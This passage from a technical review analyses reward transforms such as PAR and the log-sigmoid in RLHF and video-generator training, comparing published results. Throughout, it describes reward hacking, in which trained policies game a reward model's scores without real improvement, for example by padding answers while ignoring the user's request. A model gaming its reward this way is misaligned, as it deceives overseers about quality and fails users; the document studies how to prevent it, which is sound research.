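Even 3.8 points may overstate the difference. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of prompts alone. If the two results were independent, PAR's lead would be about 1.7 times its standard error, though testing both policies on the same prompts should make the comparison somewhat more precise. Training runs also vary, and Fu and colleagues don't report repeating any PPO run with a different random seed. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 71% and 0%, but min-max scaling could easily come first in a second set of runs.

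That would weaken the argument about curves, because min-max scaling is linear at any given moment, so an extra point of raw score is worth as much to an excellent response as to a poor one. It also doesn't subtract a reference score for each prompt. It does shrink the reward, which has the same effect on the best policy as raising the KL coefficient. If the raw scores so far span 20 points, min-max scaling divides the reward by 20, and a coefficient of 0.005 acts like 0.1. A policy that reaches a new record score widens the span and so strengthens the penalty further. Standardising also divides the reward, but if the standard deviation were 2 points, the coefficient would act like only 0.01. This difference might explain why min-max scaling worked and standardising failed, but that is a guess, because the paper doesn't give the span or the standard deviation.

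Clipping failed even though it bounds the reward at every moment, probably because the bound moves. As the policy's scores rise, the running mean rises too, which raises the upper bound.

Fu and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and a fixed ceiling, training on raw scores for two passes. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. Capping the raw score at a lower value, for example by replacing r with min(r, 5), had a similar effect. They count both results as support for bounded rewards. The ceiling test does support bounded rewards, but the KL test equally supports keeping raw scores and using a larger coefficient.

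This matters for reading the table, since every method in it had a coefficient of 0.005, a twentieth of the better setting in the KL test. The table shows which remedies were enough on their own when the KL penalty was very weak. It has no row for untreated PPO at 0.1, the cheapest alternative to PAR. (Gao and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty worked much like stopping early. Stopping early would also improve a win rate measured at the end of a run, so the two sets of results are compatible.)

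### The best checkpoint and the last one

The January 2026 results for the best checkpoints change the picture considerably.

| Reward | Win rate at best checkpoint | Win rate after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 72.2% | 47.6% |
| Raw score | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| PAR | 69.4% | 70.8% |

Untreated PPO at its best was about as good as PAR ever was. The three policies' best checkpoints are within 2.8 points of each other, too close to rank confidently. (PAR's best checkpoint scored slightly below its last one, presumably because Fu and colleagues picked it by a different measure, such as the win rate on their own test prompts.) After the peak, the raw-score policy lost everything it had gained and much more, the log-sigmoid policy lost its gains, and the PAR policy stayed where it was.

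In these runs, the sigmoid lengthened the period in which a developer could safely stop training, but it didn't produce a better policy than stopping the untreated run at the right time would have. The November 2026 version omits the best-checkpoint table, but it lists PAR's limited effect on peak performance as a limitation, and its conclusion presents easier early stopping as the main advantage.

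How much the sigmoid helps depends on how hard it is to find the best checkpoint. In these runs, DeepSeek-V3 judged ten checkpoints on 256 prompts each, with the answers in both orders. That makes 5,120 verdicts per run, which cost little compared with training. A developer with a trustworthy judge could use raw scores, keep the best checkpoint and probably do just as well. The sigmoid is more useful when there is no such judge, or when the judge makes the same mistakes as the reward model. For that case, Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, which under PAR happened while the win rate was still high. This doesn't work with the raw score, because it keeps rising as the answers get worse.

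To see how long the safe period lasts, they ran PAR, min-max scaling and WARM for a second pass through the data. The win rates of min-max scaling and WARM fell during that pass, while PAR's stayed high and fairly steady. This is the best evidence in the paper that the sigmoid's curve adds something that shrinking the reward doesn't. But two passes come to about 66,000 responses, roughly a tenth of what each of Wang and colleagues' policies produced, so PAR's win rate could still decline with longer training.

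### Where high scores stopped being informative

The threshold of about 6, above which hacking set in during the main runs, is specific to one reward model. Fu and colleagues also trained new reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. There, one Gemma2-2B run began to go wrong at a reward between about 4.5 and 5.5, and a Gemma2-9B run reached only about 3.1 before it collapsed. A ceiling of 5 would not have helped the 9B run. The offset also varies from prompt to prompt, so even within one run, a fixed ceiling on raw scores will be too low for some prompts and too high for others.

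A second test used the reward model's preference probabilities, which don't have this problem. Fu and colleagues plotted the predicted probability that the policy's answers would beat the reference answers against the policy's win rate, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. At first the two rose together, but above a predicted probability of about 0.8, a higher prediction was no longer a good sign of a higher win rate.

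With one reference, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of log 4, or about 1.4. The sigmoid is still steep there, with a slope of 0.16 compared with its maximum of 0.25. Going from a tie to a certain win raises the reward by 0.5, and 0.2 of that comes from raising the probability above 0.8. PAR therefore gives 40% of the available increase for gains that the reward model couldn't measure reliably. Fu and colleagues are right that the bound limits the incentive to pursue these gains, but some incentive remains.

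Another of their curves suggests that this region matters more than the bound itself. The curve, σ(3(z − 3)), is a sigmoid three times as steep as the standard one and shifted 3 points to the right. It lies between 0 and 1, and at z = 6 it is flatter than PAR. The win rate rose slowly at first because the slope at z = 0 is about 0.0004, and hacking still followed later in the run. Fu and colleagues attribute the hacking to the abrupt transition and saturation. A more specific explanation is that this curve gives a response less than 1% of the maximum reward until z passes 1.4. Nearly all the incentive lies where the reward model's probabilities had stopped being informative, so the policy learns mostly from unreliable scores. If that is right, a bound helps only when the policy can earn most of the reward before it reaches those scores.

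### Other models and another kind of failure

In 2025 Fu and colleagues reported results for Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. They had dropped Llama3-8B by January 2026, and the November version of their paper adds Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. These newer runs use the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, compare PAR only with raw scores, and use OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the judge.

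Raw scores led to reward hacking in three of the four models under PPO. In one example, a user asks for help comparing the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. The policy calls the Caribbean a wonderful choice and describes beaches, snorkelling and spas at length, without comparing any prices.

With Gemma2-2B, the win rate began to decline gradually after about 10,000 steps while the raw score kept rising. With Gemma2-9B, the raw score rose without real improvement between about 1,500 and 2,500 steps. Soon afterwards the raw score collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. Llama3.1-8B followed much the same pattern. PAR kept all three runs stable, with Llama3.1-8B holding a win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually under either reward, and PAR made little difference. Fu and colleagues guess that earlier reasoning training had made this model less sensitive to the choice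 of reward.

The second stage of the Gemma2-9B failure isn't reward hacking. A policy that was exploiting the reward model would keep getting high scores, and this one lost them, so the training process itself must have broken down. Fu and colleagues trace the breakdown to the critic. Large rewards are hard for it to predict, its errors make the advantages erratic, and the policy then takes steps that are too big. (The November version gives the PPO discount as 0.999. The return-variance theorem does apply at that value, but it only limits the variance to a million.)

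Runs with A2C support this explanation. A2C, short for Advantage Actor-Critic, is a simpler relative of PPO that also has a critic but doesn't clip its updates. Training Gemma2-2B with A2C on raw scores first produced ordinary reward hacking. Then the raw score fell from about 5.5 to 1.7, and the win rate eventually dropped to 40%. PAR kept the win rate near 74%. It had a smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic. So unstable training probably caused some of the failures that the sigmoid prevented, and a developer might also fix it with a lower learning rate or smaller rewards.

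Ordinary DPO is also a strong alternative to both rewards. PAR with PPO did better than DPO on Gemma2-2B, but DPO reached about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO already works well on this kind of data.

The November version includes some human judgements, which Wang and colleagues did not have. Two authors independently compared 200 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the starting model and one from a checkpoint of the Gemma2-2B run with PAR. They preferred the PAR answer in 70% and 71.5% of pairs, close to the 68.5% from the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano. On individual pairs, each author agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75% of the time and with the other author 78% of the time. These results are reassuring about the automatic judge, but they don't test PAR against raw scores, because nobody rated answers from a run trained on raw scores.

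### Why the log-sigmoid did well in 2024 and poorly here

Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid did better than raw scores. Fu and colleagues found the same, by 47.6% to 0.1% after one pass and by 72.2% to 70.5% at the best checkpoint. The two papers disagree about whether the log-sigmoid is enough to prevent hacking. No experiment has isolated the cause of this disagreement, so the explanations below are conjectures, though some fit the evidence better than others.

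The most likely explanation is the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the starting model, while Fu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005 for every reward and plotted their results against the number of training examples. That coefficient is about a quarter of the smallest value Wang and colleagues used with the log-sigmoid for helpfulness.

Using the same KL coefficient for both transforms also makes the comparison uneven. Suppose the starting model's scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 point, which puts the 85th percentile about 1 point above the average. For an average response, the log-sigmoid then has a slope of 0.74, while PAR's slope, averaged over its references, is about 0.21. For a response 4 points above the average, the slopes are 0.049 and 0.026. Because the log-sigmoid is steeper at both points, the policy trained with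 it should end up further from the starting model. Its high peak, later decline and longer answers are what one would expect from a policy that improved quickly and then moved too far. With a larger coefficient, the log-sigmoid reward might have kept its 72%.

The higher reference affects this calculation because it delays the point at which the log-sigmoid flattens. It can't explain the disagreement between the papers by itself, because Wang and colleagues also used the 85th percentile in their helpfulness runs, where it worked well. At most, the higher reference did more harm in the later runs because the KL penalty was so weak.

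The missing lower bound is a less convincing explanation. In principle, a few terrible answers could produce huge negative rewards and distort the critic's estimates. But this risk is greatest early in training, when most responses score below the 85th percentile, and the log-sigmoid run still went on to reach the highest peak of the three. By the time a policy is hacking the reward model, its scores are high, so its log-sigmoid rewards are close to 0 and hardly vary. The missing bound could still matter if the policy became erratic and started producing answers with very low scores.

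Differences in the reward models, the data and the learning rates may also have contributed, as may chance, since each method was run only once. Testing the KL explanation would require training PAR and the log-sigmoid with a range of KL coefficients and comparing them at equal distances from the starting model. Zhang and Ranganath's runs on Anthropic's data give some reason to doubt that explanation, because their log-sigmoid policies lost to the starting model at every KL coefficient they tried. Unless their noisy single-response reference caused those losses, a larger coefficient won't always be enough to make the log-sigmoid work.

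## How the reference is chosen and what a poor one does

Zhang and Ranganath compared each response with one fresh sample from the starting model, while Wang and colleagues used a high percentile of the scores of many samples. The choice of reference affects noise, and it also determines which part of the sigmoid or log-sigmoid curve the policy trains on, and so which improvements are rewarded.

### One response, three references

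Take a response with a raw score of 2 and compare it with references that score −4, 2 and 8.

| Reference score | Centred score | Slope of sigmoid | Slope of log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 8 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

With the low reference, both curves flatten too early. If good answers to this prompt score 8, a response at 2 is mediocre, but either transform gives it almost the maximum reward. Improving it to 8 would add less than 0.003.

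With the high reference, the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so the policy in effect trains on the raw score minus a constant. It still learns, but diminishing returns give it no protection until its scores approach 8. The sigmoid, by contrast, is flat again. It also curves upwards in this region, and each extra point of raw score multiplies the reward by nearly e, or about 2.7. A response that scores 6 earns 0.119, which is 48 times as much as a response that scores 2. The policy therefore gains most from rare responses with unusually high scores, and some of those will be reward hacks. The shifted curve that failed in Fu and colleagues' experiments had much the same fault, since shifting a curve 3 points to the right is the same as raising every reference by 3 points.

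If a developer is unsure where to put the reference, setting it too high is therefore safer than setting it too low with the log-sigmoid, but neither error is safe with the sigmoid. Using several references helps. If PAR averages over all three in the table, its slope at a score of 2 is 0.085, because the well-placed reference still contributes a third of its usual slope.

### Refusals, percentiles and samples

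Wang and colleagues recommend a reference score that represents a good response, is within the model's reach, and falls where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". A refusal sets a standard that doesn't depend on the starting model's abilities, and a response as harmless as a refusal is harmless enough. The same refusal would be a poor reference for helpfulness, because almost any attempt at an answer would score higher and both curves would be flat from the start.

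For helpfulness they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and estimated the 85th percentile of their scores. The model can certainly reach this level, because it already exceeds it about 15% of the time. Instead of reading the percentile directly from the samples, they trained one model to predict the mean score for a prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. The reference score is then

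predicted mean + s · predicted standard deviation,

where s is about 1.04 for the 85th percentile. These predictors also work for prompts without any samples.

The formula assumes that the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution. Suppose the starting model answers a question well 90% of the time, scoring 5, and refuses the other 10% of the time, scoring −5. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so the formula gives a reference score of about 7.1. The true 85th percentile is 5, which is also the highest score. This error does little harm with the log-sigmoid, because it only raises the slope for a good answer from 0.5 to 0.89.

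Fu and colleagues used the same normal approximation when they tested the log-sigmoid, calculating the mean and variance from reference scores. If they drew their default of ten references per prompt, the estimated percentile would have a standard error of about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for 64 samples. This is another, probably minor, difference between the two papers' log-sigmoid runs.

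Wang and colleagues call the 85th percentile a good default but don't publish a comparison with other percentiles. They chose lower references when training for helpfulness and harmlessness together, reasoning that the harder task would keep the policy from saturating the reward too soon. For best-of-k they used the median for both properties. For PPO they used the median for harmlessness and the 75th percentile for helpfulness.

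In this setting the references act as weights. A lower reference for one property makes its reward saturate sooner, which leaves more of the incentive on the other property. The helpfulness reference was raised because the best weighted sum of raw scores had given helpfulness a weight of 0.6. A rough calculation suggests that raising the reference has an effect similar in size to that weight. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a response at the starting model's median has a slope of 0.66 for helpfulness and 0.50 for harmlessness, so helpfulness gets 57% of the total slope. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it gets 61%. Unlike fixed weights, these shares change during training, and the property that scores lower relative to its reference gets more of the incentive.

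PAR compares the response with one to ten samples from the starting model, so it needs no percentile. The log-sigmoid can work with the higher reference that Wang and colleagues prefer, but that reference would make the sigmoid less steep early in training.

### What the ablations show

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of their transform separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid performed the same as using raw scores. Applying the log-sigmoid to the raw score, which is equivalent to setting the reference score to 0 for every prompt, performed worse than using raw scores.

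The first result agrees with the theory, since a constant for each prompt doesn't change the best policy. It also suggests that their critic handled the offsets well enough. The second result may have occurred because zero is too high or too low for most prompts, or because the reward model's offset varies, which makes zero too high for some prompts and too low for others.

Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern with bounded curves. The sigmoid without a reference did significantly worse than PAR with a single reference, and the hyperbolic tangent also had a higher win rate with centred scores. They attribute this to where the scores start. Centred scores begin near zero, where the curve is steepest, while uncentred scores can begin anywhere. An offset that varies between prompts would produce the same result. Subtracting the starting model's average score over the whole dataset from every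 raw score would separate the two explanations, because it would correct the starting point but leave the differences between prompts. Neither paper's ablations include this test.

The number of references mattered much less. In the PPO runs, PAR's reward and win rate followed similar curves with one reference and with ten. A single randomly drawn reference gives the same reward on average as many references, so the best policy is the same and only the noise differs. Fu and colleagues' algorithm also draws new references for each batch, so an unlucky draw doesn't carry over to later visits to the same prompt. Using one reference instead of ten avoids nine generations and nine reward-model scores per policy response.

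This result may not carry over to other transforms. Under the sigmoid, even an absurd reference can't change the reward by more than 1. Under the log-sigmoid, a reference that scores 10 points above an ordinary response gives that response a reward of about −10. Without either transform, the reward includes the full error in the reference. Shen and colleagues' contrastive rewards won by a much larger margin on helpfulness with five samples than with one.

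### Why a fixed zero fails

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Amazon, shows how far a reward model's scores can shift between sources of data. Before the final stage of post-training a language model with 106 billion parameters, the team used one open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score the preferred and rejected responses in three public datasets. The first three columns of figures below are from the report or follow directly from its figures. The last two show how far apart the sigmoid would put the two average scores, first with a reference score of 0 and then with the rejected response's score as the reference.

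| Dataset | Preferred | Rejected | Raw gap | Sigmoid gap, reference 0 | Sigmoid gap, rejected response as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 | 0.000006 | 0.493 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 | 0.050 | 0.499 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 | 0.014 | 0.485 |

The raw gaps are fairly similar, but with a reference score of 0 the sigmoid almost erases the one for Arena. The log-sigmoid does the same to Arena, but leaves a gap of 4.17 on HH-RLHF. A policy trained on a mixture of the three would therefore learn from HH-RLHF prompts and hardly at all from Arena prompts. No other constant would work either. A reference score of 5 is far below both Arena averages and far above both HH-RLHF averages. (These figures transform the average scores. Individual prompts vary around them, so the actual average gaps would differ.)

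Some of the difference between datasets may reflect real quality. The preferred Arena responses average 1,055 tokens, compared with 79 for HH-RLHF, and may well be more thorough. But comparisons within a prompt can't show how much of the difference is quality and how much is offset, and Chang and colleagues warn that the scores have no shared zero across datasets. This doesn't matter if each prompt has its own reference.

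Their own final run used raw scores without a sigmoid. It trained with GRPO, which removes the offset by subtracting the group average for each prompt. The run raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2's difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%. The reward also included a length penalty that still depended on the zero point, because it lowered the scores of overlong responses only when their raw score was positive. They trained on HH-RLHF prompts, where even the preferred responses average −4.23, so the offset alone could exempt an overlong answer from the penalty.

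### A target taken from real examples

A constant reference can work if the reward model learns from labels on single examples, because those labels fix the zero point. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, use one to strengthen a chosen attribute in generated pictures and videos, such as an oil-painting style or the look of Japanese animation. Their reward model learns from real images or videos labelled as having the attribute or not. They transform its raw score R into

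B(R) = −η · log(1 + e^((T − R)/η)),

where T is a target score and η sets the width of the bend. Since log σ(v) = −log(1 + e^(−v)), this is the same as

B(R) = η · log σ((R − T)/η).

Target-Aware Bounded Optimization is therefore a log-sigmoid with an adjustable width, η. Setting η = 1 gives Wang and colleagues' transform with T as the reference score. A larger η makes the slope fall more gradually, and multiplying the log-sigmoid by η keeps the slope close to 1 for scores far below the target.

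Weng and colleagues set T and η from the scores of real examples that have the attribute. T is the 75th percentile of those scores, and η is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, plus a tiny constant. If those percentiles are 4 and 8, then T = 8 and η = 2. The slope is 0.88 at a score of 4, 0.50 at 8 and 0.12 at 12.

Because η scales with the spread of the scores, this rule also removes the ordinary log-sigmoid's sensitivity to scores on the wrong scale. If a reward model's scores were all twice as large as they should be, T and η would double too, so each example would keep the same slope. The reward would also double, which a developer could offset by doubling the KL coefficient.

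The best width for the sigmoid's bend is less clear. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) derives a step function as the ideal reward in its theoretical model, which implies the narrowest possible bend. It then replaces the step with a sigmoid of adjustable sharpness, because with a step, a tiny change in score near the threshold can flip the reward, and many different responses receive exactly the same value.

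In the main test of their transform, Weng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter video generator towards a Japanese animation style by passing the reward model's gradients directly to the generator. A separate evaluator measured the style. Their VBench score averages subject consistency, amount of motion and aesthetic quality, and their VideoScore2 score averages visual quality, match to the prompt and physical consistency.

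| Training | Style score | VBench | VideoScore2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 0.617 | 3.88 |
| Raw reward | 69.5 | 0.577 | 3.91 |
| Bounded reward | 68.7 | 0.589 | 4.00 |

The bounded reward produced slightly less of the requested style and slightly better videos. About three-quarters of its VBench advantage over the raw reward came from more motion, though both trained models produced much less motion than the original model. For two image styles, training curves show that quality fell late in the raw-reward runs and that the bound prevented this.

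These results suggest that the bound helps modestly. Weng and colleagues selected each run's checkpoint by its style score, so they didn't compare the two video models at the same strength of style. An earlier checkpoint from the raw-reward run might have matched the bounded model on both style and quality, as Fu and colleagues' best raw-score checkpoint matched PAR. Weng and colleagues didn't vary T or η separately, so the video comparison doesn't show whether setting the width from data works better than using η = 1.

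### References that the policy outgrows

A reference fixed before training becomes easier to beat as the policy improves. Some developers choose harder references from the start. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot against answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. They used answers rated 3 out of 5 for empathy, and the policy earned a reward of 1 only when it beat the reference. Before training, they also sampled several answers to each prompt from the policy and discarded prompts on which it already did consistently well against the reference. This removes references that are too easy at the start, but the others can still become too easy as the policy improves.

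In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) replaced the reference throughout training. Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one of the policy's current responses to a prompt at random. A second language model compares the others with it, and each gets +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. They had considered using a strong response from the previous round, but concluded that it would quickly become a weak baseline as the policy improved. *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out that using a single reference also keeps the number of comparisons proportional to the size of the group. A group of 16 needs 15 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120.

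A randomly chosen reference can be unusually good or bad, in which case nearly every response gets the same reward. Jia and colleagues therefore drop a prompt if at least 13 of the 16 results are the same.

On their own writing test, the resulting model scored 3.84, compared with 2.83 for one trained with GRPO on ordinary reward scores. The unnecessary self-justification in its answers had an average length of 58, compared with 417 for the GRPO model, which had also begun to produce gibberish. But the two runs used different reward models as well as different references, so the comparison doesn't show that refreshing the reference prevented reward hacking.

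Refreshing the reference could encourage hacking if the reward is a sigmoid of reward-model scores. Suppose the original reference scores 2, an honest answer scores 6 and a hacked answer scores 10. Against the original reference, the honest answer earns 0.982 and the hacked one 0.9997, so the policy gains less than 0.02 by hacking. If the policy still starts to hack and its hacked answer becomes the new reference, the honest answer earns 0.018 and the hacked one 0.5, which makes the incentive to hack about 27 times as large. Each reward is still bounded, but with continued refreshing there is no fixed raw score beyond which the incentive to score higher stays small. If the policy has beaten its reference by writing better answers, refreshing restores a useful incentive, but we can't tell from the reward model's scores alone whether that has happened.

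The direct evidence for refreshing the reference comes from a different kind of reward. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) trains models on mathematics with a reward based on the log-ratio between a reward model's probabilities and a reference model's. Using the policy that generated the current batch as the reference model consistently worked better than keeping the starting model. This log-ratio doesn't level off at high values, so the result doesn't show the effect of losing a ceiling.

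*RRC* (2026) argues for fixed references. Its reward counts how many reference responses a new response beats, which is PAR with whole wins instead of probabilities. The reward function stays the same throughout training if the references come from a fixed model, but changes with every update if they come from the current policy, which the paper argues makes the gradients noisier and training less stable. A policy compared with fresh samples of its own also has an expected win rate of 50% however much it improves, so developers can't tell from the training reward whether it is still improving.

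Replacing the model that anchors the KL penalty is a separate decision from choosing the reference responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that replacing this model periodically works better than lowering the KL coefficient on a schedule, even when both methods have the same best policy in theory. On a summarisation task with a small model, longer gaps between replacements gave a better trade-off between true reward and KL divergence. In PAR, the same frozen model supplies both the KL penalty and the reference responses, so replacing it changes both unless the developer keeps a separate copy.

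Weng and colleagues compromise by raising the reference only up to a final limit. In a version of GRPO adapted to video, they first set the target from the scores of the original generator's attempts at the requested style, then raise it in stages to the target set from real examples. With a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter generator, this version reached a style score of 71.7, compared with 67.2 for the standard algorithm. The VBench average rose from 0.589 to 0.629, and VideoScore2 was almost unchanged. The new version also added the bounded reward, a fixed scale for the advantages and a rebalancing of the generation steps, so the rising target may account for only part of the gain.

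## When saturation removes the training signal

When the reference is too easy, or the policy has improved well beyond it, nearly every response scores on the flat part of the curve. The reward model can still rank those responses, but their transformed rewards are so close together that the ranking hardly affects training. The amount of signal left depends on how the algorithm uses the reward. Most language-model training compares the rewards of different responses, while some image and video training sends gradients directly through the reward model.

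### Small differences between responses

In basic policy-gradient training, the average update for a prompt is

E[(u(y) − ū) · ∇ log π(y | x)].

Here u(y) is the transformed reward of response y, ū is the average reward over the policy's responses to that prompt, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the network's parameters that makes y more likely. If all the responses get the same reward, whether 0 or 1, the first factor is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

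Suppose three responses have centred scores of −1, 0 and 1. Their sigmoid rewards are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, and subtracting the mean gives advantages of −0.23, 0 and 0.23. If the scores are 5, 6 and 7 instead, the rewards are 0.9933, 0.9975 and 0.9991, and every advantage is smaller than 0.004 in magnitude. The scores are equally far apart in both cases, but the largest advantage is about 70 times smaller in the second.

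Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general limit of this kind. If V(x) is the policy's average reward on prompt x and s is the standard deviation of the rewards of its responses, then

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · J · s^(2/3).

L is the length of the response in tokens, and J measures how much the network's outputs can change when its parameters change slightly. A thousandfold drop in s lowers the limit a hundredfold. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the gradient vanishes even if the policy is doing badly. PPO has the same limit plus a term for how far the policy has moved since it generated the batch, which is zero at the start of each round of updates.

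The reason is fairly simple. Each token contributes at most √2 · J to the size of ∇ log π, so the update can't exceed √2 · L · J times the average distance of the rewards from their mean. That distance is never more than s. (For rewards between −1 and 1, which the theorem assumes, this argument gives a limit at least four times tighter than the published one.)

Saturation affects each prompt separately, so a larger learning rate, which scales the update from the whole batch, is a poor fix. Adam, the standard optimiser, already does something similar by rescaling updates according to the recent size of the gradients, but it also acts on the whole batch. If half the prompts in a batch are saturated, a larger step mostly amplifies the contribution of the other half.

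Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation tasks, using two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the tasks, many prompts had low average rewards that hardly varied between responses. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text. Before fine-tuning, the model often continued the passage instead of answering, so all its responses were about equally bad. Across the NarrativeQA prompts, the initial spread of rewards correlated at 0.48 with how much PPO changed the average reward, compared with 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

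Poor exploration could also explain this, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from one. Razin and colleagues therefore built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning still made very little progress on inputs with a small spread of rewards, while supervised training quickly solved them.

On NarrativeQA, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10 with the default learning rate. Raising the rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 lowered the reward to between 0.01 and 0.05. Fine-tuning on example answers before PPO raised it to 0.54, and most of that benefit remained with only 1% of the examples. The fine-tuning worked at least partly because it made the model's responses differ in reward. None of these rewards came from a sigmoid or a model of human preferences, so the experiments establish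 the mechanism but not how often it affects PAR or the log-sigmoid. For a transformed reward, moving the reference could have a similar effect by putting the same responses on a steeper part of the curve.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn the limit on gradients into a limit on speed. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

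(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is measured at the start of training. This applies to the true reward as well as to the reward used in training. Going from centred scores of −1, 0 and 1 to scores of 5, 6 and 7 cuts the variance of the sigmoid rewards about 6,000-fold, which makes the minimum time about 18 times as long. The real slowdown could be greater, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

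A sigmoid run that takes its references from the starting model begins with enough variance that the theorem doesn't predict a slow start. But without a KL penalty, any point in training can be treated as the start of a new run, so the same limit applies once the policy has saturated its reward.

One of their experiments comes close to testing a reward transform. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, then squeezed its scores together without changing their order, so the squeezed version still ranked every pair of responses correctly, as a sigmoid of the true reward would. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's responses correctly but gave the responses more widely spread scores. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained Pythia-2.8B with each one for six passes through the data. The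 training algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Reward used in training | Variance at the start | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Five learned reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |

The true reward rose significantly more slowly when training used the squeezed version than when it used less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, training on one learned model worked better than training on the true reward. Across the five learned models and the squeezed reward, the starting variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass.

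In longer runs with the learned reward models, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Training on more accurate rewards also usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. A developer with time to spare might well prefer a more accurate reward, even if training is slower.

### Gradients that pass through the reward

An image or video generator can learn from a reward model without comparing samples. If every step from the generator's parameters to the final score is differentiable, the training code can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the score of a single image. The video generator that Weng and colleagues trained towards an animation style learned this way. By the chain rule, the gradient of the transformed reward is

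slope of the curve × gradient of the raw score.

The transform's slope multiplies the update. At a centred score of 5, both the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid reduce the raw gradient to about 0.7% of its size, and at 7 they reduce it to about 0.09%.

Policy-gradient training and training through the reward can behave quite differently on the same samples. If one response scores −7 and another scores 7, their sigmoid rewards are 0.001 and 0.999, so policy-gradient training gets a clear signal to favour the second. Training through the reward gets almost no signal from either, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both scores. The two methods agree more closely when a group's scores are close together, because the difference between two transformed rewards is then roughly the sigmoid's slope there times the difference between the raw scores.

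The choice of curve therefore matters more for direct gradients. A generator whose first images score −7 would barely learn under a sigmoid, while the log-sigmoid passes on 99.9% of the gradient at that score. Weng and colleagues' adjustable log-sigmoid lowered their generator's style score only slightly, so the flattening doesn't seem to have stopped learning too early.

### A video model that stalled on sigmoid rewards

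The clearest reported case of a sigmoid removing the training signal is in *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *SHIFT* aims to stop video generators from producing nearly static clips, a common side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. Its reward models are discriminators, networks trained to tell real videos from generated ones by their motion. A discriminator's raw output, or logit, is the log-odds that a video is real.

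Each update combines a term that trains the generator on its own videos, weighted by their advantages, with a term that trains it on real videos. A video's advantage is its reward minus the generated batch's average, without division by the standard deviation. No gradients pass through the discriminator, so the signal depends on differences in reward between videos, as in policy-gradient training.

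When Ye and colleagues used the sigmoid of the logit as the reward, the advantages shrank to almost nothing and training effectively stalled. They switched to raw logits and clipped the advantages to a fixed range. They describe this comparison only in words, so the size of the effect is unclear. By their formula, an update with zero advantages still amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on real videos, the procedure that had made the clips static.

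This result is weak evidence against PAR, because Ye and colleagues did not subtract a reference score. They had already trained the discriminators to recognise the original generator's videos as fake, so the logits for generated videos were probably well below zero. Suppose three videos have logits of −7, −6 and −5. With a plain sigmoid, the advantages are again below 0.004. If the reference is a typical generated video with a logit of −6, the centred scores are −1, 0 and 1, and the largest advantage is 0.23. The log-sigmoid keeps the differences between neighbouring rewards close to 1 even without a reference.

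The sigmoid reward's small scale may also have contributed. A sigmoid can't vary by more than 1, and SHIFT divides rewards by a temperature. Ye and colleagues tested temperatures of 1, 10 and 100. At 10, even a perfectly placed sigmoid could vary by only 0.1, which is small compared with the real-video term. Giving the reward term more weight might have fixed part of the problem.

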